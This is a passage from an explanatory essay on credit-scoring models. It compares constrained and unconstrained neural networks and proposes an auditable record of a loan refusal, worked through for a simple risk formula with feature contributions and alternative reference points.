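How much accuracy a lender would lose depends on its data. Nair and colleagues trained one neural network without constraints and another with constraints that, for instance, prevented more late payments from lowering the predicted risk. On new cases, the constrained network scored 0.797 and the unconstrained one 0.787, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of customers by risk. The difference is small and the data were simulated, but the constraints at least didn't reduce accuracy. They also rule out absurd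 reasons, such as refusing someone for having too few late payments. The constrained network still isn't readable, so the comparison doesn't settle Rudin's claim.

A readable model removes doubt about whether the explanation matches the model, and if it is also additive, it removes the problem of joint effects. The lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. The loan formula fits on one line, yet debt and missed payments get equal scores under one reference and different scores under another.

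### A record an auditor could check

An auditor can't judge these choices from the notice alone. The lender should therefore keep a record of each refusal with enough detail for somebody else to repeat the calculation. For our applicant, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and rule | The exact version of d·m² − y used that day; refuse above 1 |
| Data and sources | Debt of 30,000; two missed payments, with dates and the bank that reported them; two years in the job |
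| Result | Risk score of 10, refused; the officer did not overrule it |
| Reference | Ten customers who only just passed, selected by a rule fixed before the application |
| Groups | None; three separate features |
| Contributions | Missed payments 5.4, debt 2.7, years in the job 0.9; total 9 = 10 − 1 |
| Other references | Typical approved applicant: missed payments 6, debt 5, years in the job 0. Zero baseline: missed payments 6, debt 6, years in the job −2 |
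| Single changes that reverse the refusal | One missed payment, a debt of 7,500, or eleven years in the job |
| Reasons sent | Two missed payments, with dates; debt of 30,000 |
| Dispute | What the applicant challenged, what the lender found, and the new risk score |

Caraker and colleagues warn that retraining can change which reason comes first, so the lender has to keep the exact model. The auditor can then run that model on the stored data, recalculate the contributions and compare them with the reasons in the notice.

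Some problems appear only across many records. The auditor can count how often the main reason changes under the other references, and test whether the lender's chosen reference tends to favour reasons that applicants can't easily check. If many applicants successfully challenge the same bank's reports of missed payments, the lender should recheck its other refusals that relied on that bank's reports.
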